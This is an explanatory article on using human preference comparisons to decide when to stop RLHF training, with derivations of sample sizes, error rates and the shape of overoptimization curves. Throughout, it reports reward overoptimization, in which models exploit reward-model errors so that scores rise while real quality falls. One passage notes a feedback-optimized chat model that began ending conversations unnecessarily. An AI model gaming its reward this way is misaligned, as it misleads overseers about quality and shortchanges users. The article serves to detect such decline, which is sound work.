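# Using human preference comparisons to decide when to stop training: sample sizes, error rates and costs

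## What does it mean to use human comparisons as a stop signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the work that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. The judgments normally serve as training data, but they can also help developers decide when to stop training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. They ask people to compare a newer checkpoint's outputs with an older one's, and stop training when people start to prefer the older one's. Each round of comparisons on one checkpoint is called a check.

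People disagree with one another, their choices vary from prompt to prompt, and their time costs money. A check therefore gives an estimate with some error, and a developer who relies on it will sometimes make the wrong decision.

### The training loop

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give an early, well-documented account of the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. At OpenAI, they trained models to summarize Reddit posts, starting with a model that had learned the task by imitating human-written summaries. They then sampled pairs of summaries of the same post and paid people to choose the better one. They released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

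Next they fitted a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, the score, for a given prompt and output. Training adjusts it until the outputs people preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. Finally, the main model (the "policy" in the technical literature) generates new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the changed model's outputs and repeat the process.

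Stiennon and colleagues did not train on the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over outputs from the model in training, equals the KL distance, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

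A developer who uses a KL penalty still has to decide how long to train. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that it affected true quality much as stopping early did, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Choosing the penalty's coefficient, β, is also a guess about when to stop.

The reward score cannot show when to stop training, because training optimizes it directly, and a model can raise it by exploiting the reward model's errors as well as by writing better outputs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the score kept rising while a separate measure of true quality peaked and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

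Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges to produce that separate measure, because collecting enough human labels would be expensive. Estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, detecting small differences takes more, and tracking quality over a whole run means paying for the measurement repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises practitioners to save blind human comparison, which it calls the gold standard, for the final choice of model because it is too slow and expensive to use during training.

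*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) rejects early stopping for DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, on the grounds that developers cannot monitor output quality during training. In its experiments, a higher (worse) loss on held-out comparisons went with a better win rate, so stopping on the loss selected a poor checkpoint. The evidence about the loss is useful, but the claim that developers cannot monitor quality seems too strong if they are willing to pause training and pay for human votes. They would then need to decide how many votes to collect and how often.

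### One check, step by step

1. Draw a random sample of prompts that resemble the intended use and that played no part in training.
2. Generate one output per prompt from the current checkpoint and one from a comparison model.
3. Strip the model names and randomize which output appears first, so that a rater's habit of favoring one position cannot favor one model.
4. Ask raters to choose the better output in each pair.
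5. Match the choices to the models again and compute the win rate, the share of votes that went to the current checkpoint.
6. Continue the run, stop it, or return to an earlier checkpoint.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contains a small example of steps 1 to 5. The researchers used 150 prompts to compare a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Three non-expert annotators saw each pair of responses in random order, labelled only as Response A and Response B. The researchers then matched the choices to the models, recorded each as a win, tie or loss for the trained model, and took the majority label for each pair.

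Step 4 can take more work than it appears to. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, because this exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The raters then marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Most pairs went to only one rater so that the team could label as many pairs as possible. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers instead collected votes inside conversations. At every turn, a crowdworker saw a response from each of two models and picked one. Late in the project, the team put several RLHF models into this interface together, partly to monitor progress. They were comparing finished models from successive rounds of training, which is coarser than checking a single run as it proceeds, but the voting works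 the same way.

Raters sometimes have no preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards these ties and points out that this is a best case, because including them can only reduce the information in each judgment. A developer who expects a third of the votes to be ties needs to collect 150 votes to get 100 decisive ones.

The comparison model chosen in step 2 determines how a drop in quality appears in the win rate. If the comparison model is the best earlier checkpoint, a drop appears as a win rate below 50%. If it is the starting model, the current checkpoint may still win well over half of its comparisons after its quality has begun to drop, and the drop appears only as a lower win rate than at the previous check. Stiennon and colleagues instead compared against a fixed set of human-written summaries, where a drop also appears only relative to the previous check.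 The best earlier checkpoint is the most direct comparison for deciding when to stop.

In step 6, the developer usually stops the run and goes back to an earlier checkpoint, because the model was at its best some time before the fall became visible.

### What 100 votes can establish

Suppose that raters compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one on 100 prompts, one vote each, and prefer the current checkpoint 45 times. The win rate is 45%, so the preference margin δ, its distance from 50%, is 0.05. With only 100 votes, a margin this small could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that quality has fallen.

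The standard error gives the typical size of the gap between a measured win rate and the rate that an unlimited number of votes would produce. For yes-or-no outcomes, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, in which p is the measured rate and n the number of independent votes:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.45 × 0.55 / 100 ) ≈ 0.05

The standard error is 5 percentage points, as large as the apparent fall. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 35% to about 55%, so the votes are compatible with a severe fall, no change or a modest improvement. Two equally good checkpoints would produce 45 or fewer wins in about 18% of such checks. The developer can't conclude anything from this result, including that the two checkpoints are equally good. Lee stresses this last point because an inconclusive comparison may mean only that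 the developer bought too few votes.

A developer needs a rule for acting on results like this, and should choose it before seeing the votes. Its significance level is the probability that it signals a fall when there is none. Its power is the probability that it signals a real fall of a stated size. Researchers often set the significance level at 5% and aim for power of 80% or 90%. The following table applies the binomial distribution to three possible rules for a check of 100 votes.

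| Stop if the current checkpoint wins | Chance of stopping when the true win rate is 50% | Power when the true win rate is 45% | Chance of missing that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 votes or fewer | 18% | 54% | 46% |
| 42 votes or fewer | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 40 votes or fewer | 3% | 18% | 82% |

None of these rules is good. The strictest rarely halts a healthy run, but it misses a true fall to 45% about four times in five. The most lenient catches that fall only slightly more than half the time, and it halts nearly one in five healthy runs at a single check.

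### Three ways a stop signal fails

A false stop halts a run whose quality has not fallen, and the developer loses whatever improvement was still to come. A missed fall is a real drop in quality that a check fails to detect, so the run continues. Detection delay is the amount of training done between the start of a fall and its detection. It grows with each missed fall and with the gap between checks, since nobody can detect a fall before the next round of votes. A developer who has saved checkpoints wastes computing time during the delay but can still recover the better model. Checkpoints don't help if nobody notices the fall before release.

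With a fixed budget, reducing one of these failures makes another worse. The table shows how moving the threshold trades false stops against missed falls. Buying more votes per check reduces both, but then the budget covers fewer checks. A thousand votes are enough for ten checks of 100, each with a standard error of 5 points, or two checks of 500, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If those two checks come at the middle and end of the run, a fall that begins just after the first continues for half the run before the second.

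*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats stopping as a detection problem of this kind and studies it in a simulator of a computing platform shared by many training runs. Its rule halts a run after the evaluation score declines a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulated workload of 200 jobs, most of them RLHF runs, the rule halted 127 jobs when set to one decline and 93 when set to two. When set to four or more, it halted at most two jobs and so missed nearly every deterioration. With two declines, 98% of the halted runs were ones the simulator had programmed to deteriorate, and the rule halted only 1.5% of the healthy RLHF runs.

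Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. These figures are more useful for illustrating the trade-offs than for predicting results with human raters, because Zhang and colleagues chose how noisy their evaluation scores were. In a human check, the noise depends on the raters and on how many votes the developer can afford.

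### The Bradley–Terry model

Win rates are awkward to add and subtract. If a checkpoint beats the starting model 65% of the time and a later one beats it 60% of the time, the later checkpoint has probably become worse, but the difference of five points is not itself the result of a contest between the two. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing link. As Lambert sets it out, each competitor i has a quality score rᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

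P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

The same statement is simpler in terms of odds. If P is the probability of winning, the odds are P/(1 − P), and the model says that

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = rᵢ − rⱼ

The log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two quality scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the log-odds, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

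In the example, the log-odds against the starting model are 0.62 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.41 for the later one. The later checkpoint therefore scores about 0.21 lower, which corresponds to a 44.7% win rate against the earlier one. Near 50%, the preference margin is about a quarter of the score difference, so a difference of 0.20 gives a margin of 0.05. Some laboratories report the same quantity on the Elo scale used in chess. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a conversion of about 174 Elo points per unit of score, which makes a 45% win rate a deficit of about 35 points.

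Reward models use the same equation. Developers fit them to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, so a difference in reward score implies a predicted win rate, which human comparisons can test. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of successive versions of a commercial chat model, reports both predicted and measured win rates for versions developed before the public launch. Each new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of human comparisons against the version immediately before it. The reward model had predicted between 53.6% and 57.6%, so even its lowest prediction was above the highest measured rate.

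The model is an approximation because it assumes that a single score can describe each checkpoint. It cannot represent a case in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or show that a checkpoint has improved on some kinds of prompt and got worse on others. A developer who compares every checkpoint only with the starting model must rely on this assumption to infer that the current checkpoint is worse than an earlier one, and the result includes the error of two measurements. If raters instead compare the current checkpoint directly with the best earlier one, the developer needs only one measurement and does not need the assumption.

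## How large a fall must a check be able to detect?

Detecting a smaller fall takes more votes, so a developer has to decide which falls are worth paying to detect. That depends on how fast quality declines after its peak. Two early experiments measured the decline with human raters. Most later experiments, including the one that produced a widely used formula for the quality curve, used a large model in place of people. Under that formula, quality declines so slowly at first that a check of ordinary size would miss the decline, but the model loses very little during that time.

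### Experiments with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization models against an early version of their reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually labelers preferred summaries less often as their reward scores rose. Each model came from a separate run, so the experiment compares runs with different amounts of optimization rather than checkpoints from one run.

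The team published the curve as a plot with error bars of one standard error, but did not state how many votes each point is based on. Their list of training data gives some idea of the scale, since it includes 981, 215 and 208 comparisons with human-written summaries for three models trained on the same early reward model, at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. If the plotted points are based on similar numbers, their standard errors are between about 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points, and only a large fall would be visible. The team did produce a large fall by training one of the plotted models to a KL distance of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two models they finally adopted. The summaries from the model at 250 were long, poor and full of oddities, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

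They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores without further training. In tests with n up to 2,048, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a lower level when the score was ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when it came from a learned reward model.

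Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found a similar rise and fall on general instructions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against a reward model fitted to crowdworkers' choices. Human raters preferred the starting model's output to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, 44.3% of the time, and the selected PPO model's output 55.1% of the time. The win rate fell with further training. The peak typically came after 40 to 80 of the 390 planned steps, so a developer who completed the run would have trained five to ten times too long.

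The fall was harder to see with best-of-n sampling. The human win rate peaked at 51% around n = 16 and was 50.7% at n = 1,024. The standard evaluation used 805 instructions, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these two figures don't establish a fall. The evidence for a fall is the shape of the whole curve.

Dubois and colleagues then used GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, instead of crowdworkers, to label the training data and judge the results. The win rate didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. They suspected that inconsistent human labels produce a less accurate reward model, which is easier to exploit. To test this, they reversed a fraction of the simulated labels at random. Best-of-n sampling showed a fall when they reversed 25% or 35% of the labels, but not when they reversed 17.5% or none. If the simulated raters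 are too consistent, a developer who tests a stopping rule in simulation could therefore wrongly conclude that a run has no peak.

### What later experiments add

Few researchers have repeated these measurements with people. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, note that most studies of overoptimization use a powerful "gold" model instead, as does theirs. Their results help explain why quality declines. The reward model chose the same winner as the gold model 75.9% of the time when every token (a word fragment that a language model produces) in the responses had support in the reward model's training data, but only 58.1% of the time when some tokens had none. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on.

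Test scores fell by very different amounts in two experiments from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where researchers rewarded models for satisfying written grading criteria, then tested them on a separate set of questions. In a medical run, the test score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and later fell by about 3 points, while the score used for training rose to 72%. In a science run, the test score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

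The decline can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model answered 50% of 84 held-out questions correctly at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. The first drop was only five questions and could be chance. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. A developer who first checked halfway through this run would have found the problem far too late. However, these losses of accuracy don't translate directly into preference margins.

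*AutoRule* (2025) comes closer to a series of checks. The researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps and estimated its win rate against the starting model on 128 examples, using automatic evaluation. The win rates of two baseline methods declined after step 52. With 128 independent votes, the standard error would be about 4.4 percentage points, so a single low measurement is weak evidence of a decline, but a decline that persists over many neighboring checkpoints is more convincing.

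Two studies of deployed chat models measured users' responses, although neither followed one run past its peak. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared two versions of a model that were given different weights on predicted "Love" reactions. Actual Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavy one, even though the heavily weighted version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. In *CharacterFlywheel*, seven of eight versions deployed after launch improved user engagement in week-long tests. Its developers collected new data for each version and kept updates small enough to avoid overfitting. These studies show that optimization doesn't always produce a visible fall in the human measure, at least over the range the developers tried.

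### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues offer the most useful description of the curve, although it rests entirely on the scores of their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices and trained language models against those. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and the starting model's score is zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement.

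The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives the score at the peak:

R(d*) = βd*

This is also the total gain from training, because the starting score is zero. Now suppose that training continues until d is a fraction x beyond the peak, so that d = d*(1 + x). The score becomes

R(d*(1 + x)) = βd*(1 + x)(1 − log(1 + x))

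Dividing by βd* and subtracting from 1 gives the share of the gain that the model has lost:

L(x) = (1 + x) log(1 + x) − x

For small x, this is approximately x²/2, so halving the distance past the peak cuts the share lost to about a quarter. α and β drop out, so the share lost depends only on how far past the peak training has gone.

The position of the peak, by contrast, is very sensitive to α and β. If α/β is 3, lowering β by 10% moves the peak about 40% further out in d. Gao and colleagues found that as they enlarged the reward model, α stayed nearly constant and β fell, so larger reward models allowed more training before the peak. A developer who changes the reward model therefore can't safely reuse the stopping point from an earlier run.

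Best-of-n sampling follows a different curve, R(d) = d(α − βd), and the corresponding loss is x². Near the peak, that is twice the loss under reinforcement learning at the same relative distance.

### A worked example

Suppose that raters prefer the peak checkpoint to the starting model 70% of the time. Treating differences in reward as Bradley–Terry log-odds, the total gain is

log(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.847

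At 50% past the peak, the share lost is 1.5 × log(1.5) − 0.5, or about 0.108. The checkpoint has therefore lost 0.108 × 0.847, or about 0.092, in log-odds. Its expected win rate against the peak checkpoint is 1 / (1 + e^0.092), which is 47.7%. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

| Distance past the peak in d | KL distance, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of gain lost | Win rate against the peak checkpoint | Preference margin δ | Win rate against the starting model |
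|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.56 | 2.9% | 49.4% | 0.006 | 69.5% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 10.8% | 47.7% | 0.023 | 68.0% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 38.6% | 41.9% | 0.081 | 62.7% |

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the peak came at step 400, the three rows would correspond to about steps 500, 600 and 800.

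At step 500, raters would choose the current checkpoint over the best one in 49.4% of comparisons, a fall of 0.6 percentage points from an even split. Even a check as large as the 805-instruction evaluation in Dubois and colleagues has a standard error almost three times the size of this fall. Missing it does little harm, though, because the model keeps 97% of its gain from training. By step 800 the fall is 13 times as large, and the model has lost more than a third of its gain.

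A fall to 45%, the earlier example for a check of 100 votes, occurs when d is about 76% larger than at the peak. By then the model has lost about 24% of its gain.

The margins are smaller when training improves the model less. The results of Dubois and colleagues imply that their PPO model would beat its starting model about 61% of the time, if the Bradley–Terry model holds. With a gain of that size, the three margins in the table shrink to about 0.003, 0.012 and 0.042. Each margin still represents the same share of the gain lost, but raters have a smaller difference to notice.

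### How far to trust the example

The calculation assumes that human preference declines the same way as the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues tested their formula on one family of language models and one distribution of prompts, mostly with default training settings. They also caution that the formula probably fails near the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. This matters less here because the table uses the curve only at and beyond the peak.

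Treating rewards as log-odds is a separate assumption. Gao and colleagues rescaled the gold scores, so a score difference of 1 in their plots doesn't correspond to any particular human win rate. The example uses the 70% win rate to set the scale and, like the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each checkpoint has a single score.

The step numbers also depend on the training settings. With a strong KL penalty, the KL distance can level off, and several hundred more steps may add very little to d. A run can also deteriorate much faster than the formula predicts, as the legal model may have done. An abrupt collapse is easy to detect if a check soon follows. Deciding how many votes to buy is harder for the smooth decline that the formula describes.

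### When the reward model is retrained

Many developers don't keep training against one reward model. In iterated RLHF, they retrain it on new comparisons between rounds of training. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if k rounds each covered an equal part of the total distance d, and if α and β stayed the same from one round to the next:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For k rounds, repeating the derivation with the extra term puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so four rounds would give four times the gain of one. The paper predicts that this relationship will fail beyond some number of rounds.

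Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a more modest benefit. They simulated four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round they trained a 410-million-parameter language model for 6,000 steps and evaluated it every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL distances. Some overoptimization remained, though, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round.

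The simulation by Wolf and colleagues is an imperfect test of the calculation by Gao and colleagues. Its most reliable method pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted training from the original model each time, whereas the calculation assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last model, the model failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Their rounds also ran well past the peak, which shorter rounds might avoid.

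If a developer starts each round from the previous round's final checkpoint, a missed fall can damage later rounds too. Starting the next round from the best saved checkpoint instead avoids much of this risk, but the developer first has to notice that the final checkpoint is worse.

### Choosing the smallest fall worth acting on

A check should have enough votes to detect the smallest fall that would change what the developer does. No check can reliably detect every fall, because the margin approaches zero near the peak, so the number of votes needed grows without limit.

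Practitioners' rules of thumb for improvements suggest a starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a win rate above 55% against the starting model as a meaningful improvement and one above 65% as a strong one. Applying the first standard in reverse, a checkpoint has become meaningfully worse if it wins only 45% of comparisons with its best predecessor, which is a preference margin of 0.05.

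However, the same margin can mean losing very different shares of the gain from training. It is about a quarter of the gain in the worked example and nearly half of the smaller gain in Dubois and colleagues.

It is more sensible to start with the share of the gain that the developer would accept losing. If G is the expected gain in log-odds and s is that share, then for small falls

δ ≈ Gs / 4

With the 70% win rate in the example, G is 0.847. Accepting a loss of up to a quarter of the gain gives a margin of about 0.05, and up to a tenth gives about 0.02. For a run expected to beat its starting model 61% of the time, a quarter of the gain corresponds to a margin of about 0.03. The acceptable loss depends on how the model will be used. A small fall may matter a great deal in a product with millions of users, but very little in a research run that someone will soon repeat with different settings.

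The size of fall a check should detect also depends on how much gain a run loses by stopping too early. Under the formula, a run that stops 25% short of the peak, measured in d, misses 3.4% of the available gain, slightly more than it would lose by going 25% past. Stopping halfway to the peak misses about 15%, although the formula is less reliable that close to the starting model. A developer who reacts to every slight drop in the win rate could easily lose more by stopping early than by letting a small decline continue.

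The margin in a real check will often be smaller than in the table, because the developer doesn't have a checkpoint saved exactly at the peak. Suppose the best saved checkpoint is 25% before the peak and the current one is 50% past it. The expected margin between them is 0.016, compared with 0.023 between the peak and the current checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often narrows this difference and requires only more storage, since raters don't have to compare every saved checkpoint.

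A margin of 0.05 is reasonable for a run with a gain like the one in the example. The model could get moderately worse before the check is likely to detect it, but the developer avoids paying for votes to find differences that hardly matter. A developer who expects a smaller gain, or who plans to continue training from the checkpoint the run ends on, has good reason to choose 0.02 or 0.03 instead.

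## How many comparisons does one check need?

A check that compares two checkpoints directly needs about 600 votes to detect a fall to a 45% win rate, and about 3,900 to detect a fall to 48%. Both figures allow a 5% chance of a false stop and a 20% chance of missing the fall. The number of votes needed varies with the inverse square of the distance below 50%, so a fall half as large takes four times as many votes to detect.

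### Deriving the formula

Suppose raters cast n independent votes. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the measured win rate varies around 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 1/(2√n). The developer stops the run when the measured rate is below some threshold c. To hold the probability of a false stop at α, the threshold must lie z_α standard errors below 50%:

c = 0.5 − z_α / (2√n)

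The value of z_α comes from the normal distribution, and is 1.645 when α is 5%.

If the current checkpoint's true win rate is 0.5 − δ, the measured rate varies around that value instead, with nearly the same standard error. To miss the fall with a probability of only β, the threshold must lie z_β standard errors above the true rate:

c = 0.5 − δ + z_β / (2√n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

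n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (4δ²)

Lee uses the same formula for a two-sided test, which detects a difference in either direction and splits the 5% between the two directions. With 90% power, the formula becomes 2.63/δ². A stop check only has to detect falls, so a one-sided test is enough. With 80% power, the formula for that test is 1.55/δ².

| Preference margin δ | Win rate of the current checkpoint | Votes, two-sided 5% test, 90% power | Votes, one-sided 5% test, 80% power |
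|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 263 | 155 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 1,051 | 618 |
| 0.03 | 47% | 2,919 | 1,717 |
| 0.02 | 48% | 6,567 | 3,864 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 26,269 | 15,456 |

The calculations below use the one-sided standard unless noted otherwise. Under that standard, the developer stops training if the current checkpoint wins 288 or fewer of 618 votes (46.6%).

The formula is a good approximation at these margins. For detecting a 65% win rate with a two-sided 5% test and 90% power, it gives 117 observations, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favor their own answers, gives about 114.

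Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were much more optimistic in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, concluding that 50 examples are enough to find out which of two summarizers people prefer. That is plausible for one of their pairs, in which the better model won 79% of comparisons and the formula gives about 20 votes. In another pair, the better model won only 54%, which would require almost 1,000 votes. They tested how stable their results were by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the same 100 articles. This shows how well 50 articles reproduce the result for those 100, but not whether another 100 would give the same winner.

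Machine translation researchers have had the same problem on a larger scale. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022, *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*) examined 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 human ratings per system on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to French, the comparisons could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2 points. By the inverse-square rule, detecting the median difference would take about ten times as many ratings.

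### The cost of catching a fall early

In the earlier worked example, the margins at 25%, 50% and 100% past the peak were 0.006, 0.023 and 0.081. Detecting them takes about 41,000, 2,900 and 240 votes respectively, calculated from the unrounded margins. Catching the fall at 25% past the peak instead of 50% therefore takes about 14 times as many votes.

Close to the peak, the ratio approaches 16, because halving the distance divides the margin by four and so multiplies the votes by 4².

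Solving the formula for the margin shows that a check of n votes can detect a margin of about 1.24/√n. This can be converted into a share of the gain from training, as in the same worked example.

| Votes in the check | Margin it detects with 80% power | Share of the gain already lost at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 60% |
| 250 | 0.079 | 37% |
| 600 | 0.051 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 19% |
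| 3,000 | 0.023 | 11% |

A check of 100 votes is mainly useful for detecting a collapse. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 600 greatly reduces the damage that can go unnoticed. Beyond 1,000 votes, each further improvement is expensive and protects a smaller part of the gain.

### Direct comparison or a fixed baseline

Suppose the earlier checkpoint beats a fixed baseline, such as the starting model, 70% of the time, and the current checkpoint beats it 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the current checkpoint would win about 44.3% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. This is 5.7 percentage points below an even split, a margin that takes about 480 votes to detect.

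The developer could instead measure each checkpoint against the baseline and subtract. Both measurements have errors, so the formula has to include the variance of each:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 6.18 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,080

Each checkpoint needs 1,080 votes, so the comparison takes 2,160 in total, 4.5 times as many as the direct one. Reusing the earlier checkpoint's votes from a previous check reduces the number of new votes to 1,080, which is still more than double what the direct comparison needs.

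A baseline much weaker than the checkpoints further increases the number of votes needed, because a given difference in quality changes the win rate less when that rate is close to 100%. If the earlier checkpoint beat the baseline 90% of the time, the same fall in quality would lower the win rate by only 2.3 points, and the developer would need about 2,400 votes per checkpoint. Even a baseline as good as the earlier checkpoint would require about 950 votes per checkpoint.

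Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with AI judges in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for the others on 750 prompts. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts did little to separate the other models. With o3 as the baseline, the judge's verdicts for an average pair of models differed on only 45% of prompts. The best baseline, o3 Mini, raised this to 61%.

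They calculate that detecting a 55–45 split among the prompts with differing verdicts takes 617 such prompts, or 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3. They advise comparing models directly when there are three or fewer and no natural baseline. The percentages may differ with human raters, but the advice suits a stop check, which compares only two checkpoints. A fixed baseline is still useful for plotting a whole run on one scale.

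### Using the same prompts for both checkpoints

In a direct comparison, both checkpoints answer the same prompt, so an unusually hard prompt can't count against only one of them. A developer who uses a fixed baseline can get some of the same benefit by testing both checkpoints on one set of prompts. If their results on individual prompts have a correlation of ρ, the variance term in the formula becomes

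p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For the fall from 70% to 65%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the votes needed per checkpoint from 1,080 to about 760, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 540. The direct comparison still takes fewer votes in total unless the correlation exceeds about 0.78.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed on ordinary benchmarks. Kotawala (2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*) analyzed 40 comparisons of benchmark accuracy and found that the required number of prompts was a median of 2.15 times as high under the formula for separate sets of prompts as under the paired formula. Human votes probably correlate less than these automatically graded answers, because raters add their own variation.

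Kotawala also identifies a mistake that is easy to make in these calculations, which is to take a sample size based on the variance of only one model's results and multiply it by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. The difference between two models includes the variance of both, so this gives about half the correct number. For example, distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 prompts (two-sided 5% test, 80% power), but the mistaken calculation gives 515. Kotawala doesn't establish how often researchers make this mistake. A developer who made it when planning a one-sided check would have power of about 55% instead of the intended 80%.

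A worked example by Miller calls for 969 questions, but the correct number is about 730. The example reduces the variance of the difference by only a third, whereas a correlation of 0.5 halves it when the variances are equal.

Pairing removes some of the error from the choice of prompts, but a model's outputs also vary when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on a coding benchmark. After pairing, the choice of prompts contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the randomness of the outputs. Averaging several outputs per prompt could therefore make the comparison much more precise.

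Generating more outputs for the same prompts is worthwhile when software grades the outputs. In a human check, each extra pair of outputs needs another vote, and using that vote on a new prompt reduces both kinds of error. Fresh outputs for old prompts make more sense when the developer has run out of suitable new prompts.

### Margins between real models

Lee measured preference margins in votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website enter their own prompts and choose between the answers of two anonymous models. MT-Bench is a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and grading criteria. This table shows the number of votes needed for a two-sided 5% test with 90% power.

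| | Chatbot Arena margin | Votes | MT-Bench margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |
| Median near-tie | 0.072 | 506 | 0.037 | 1,878 |

Lee counts a pair as a near-tie if its margin is 0.10 or less. By this definition, 6 of the 34 (17.6%) Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes were near-ties, as were 3 of the 15 (20%) MT-Bench pairs. The paper sometimes links the 0.10 limit to a requirement of 500 or more votes, but that is the requirement for the median near-tie. A margin of exactly 0.10 needs about 263 votes.

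The near-ties are the relevant cases for a stop check because two checkpoints from one run may be very similar. Most of Lee's pairs are different models, often with obvious differences in quality. For the commercial chat model discussed earlier, detecting even the largest margin between successive versions, 0.025, would take about 2,500 votes with a one-sided test and 80% power.

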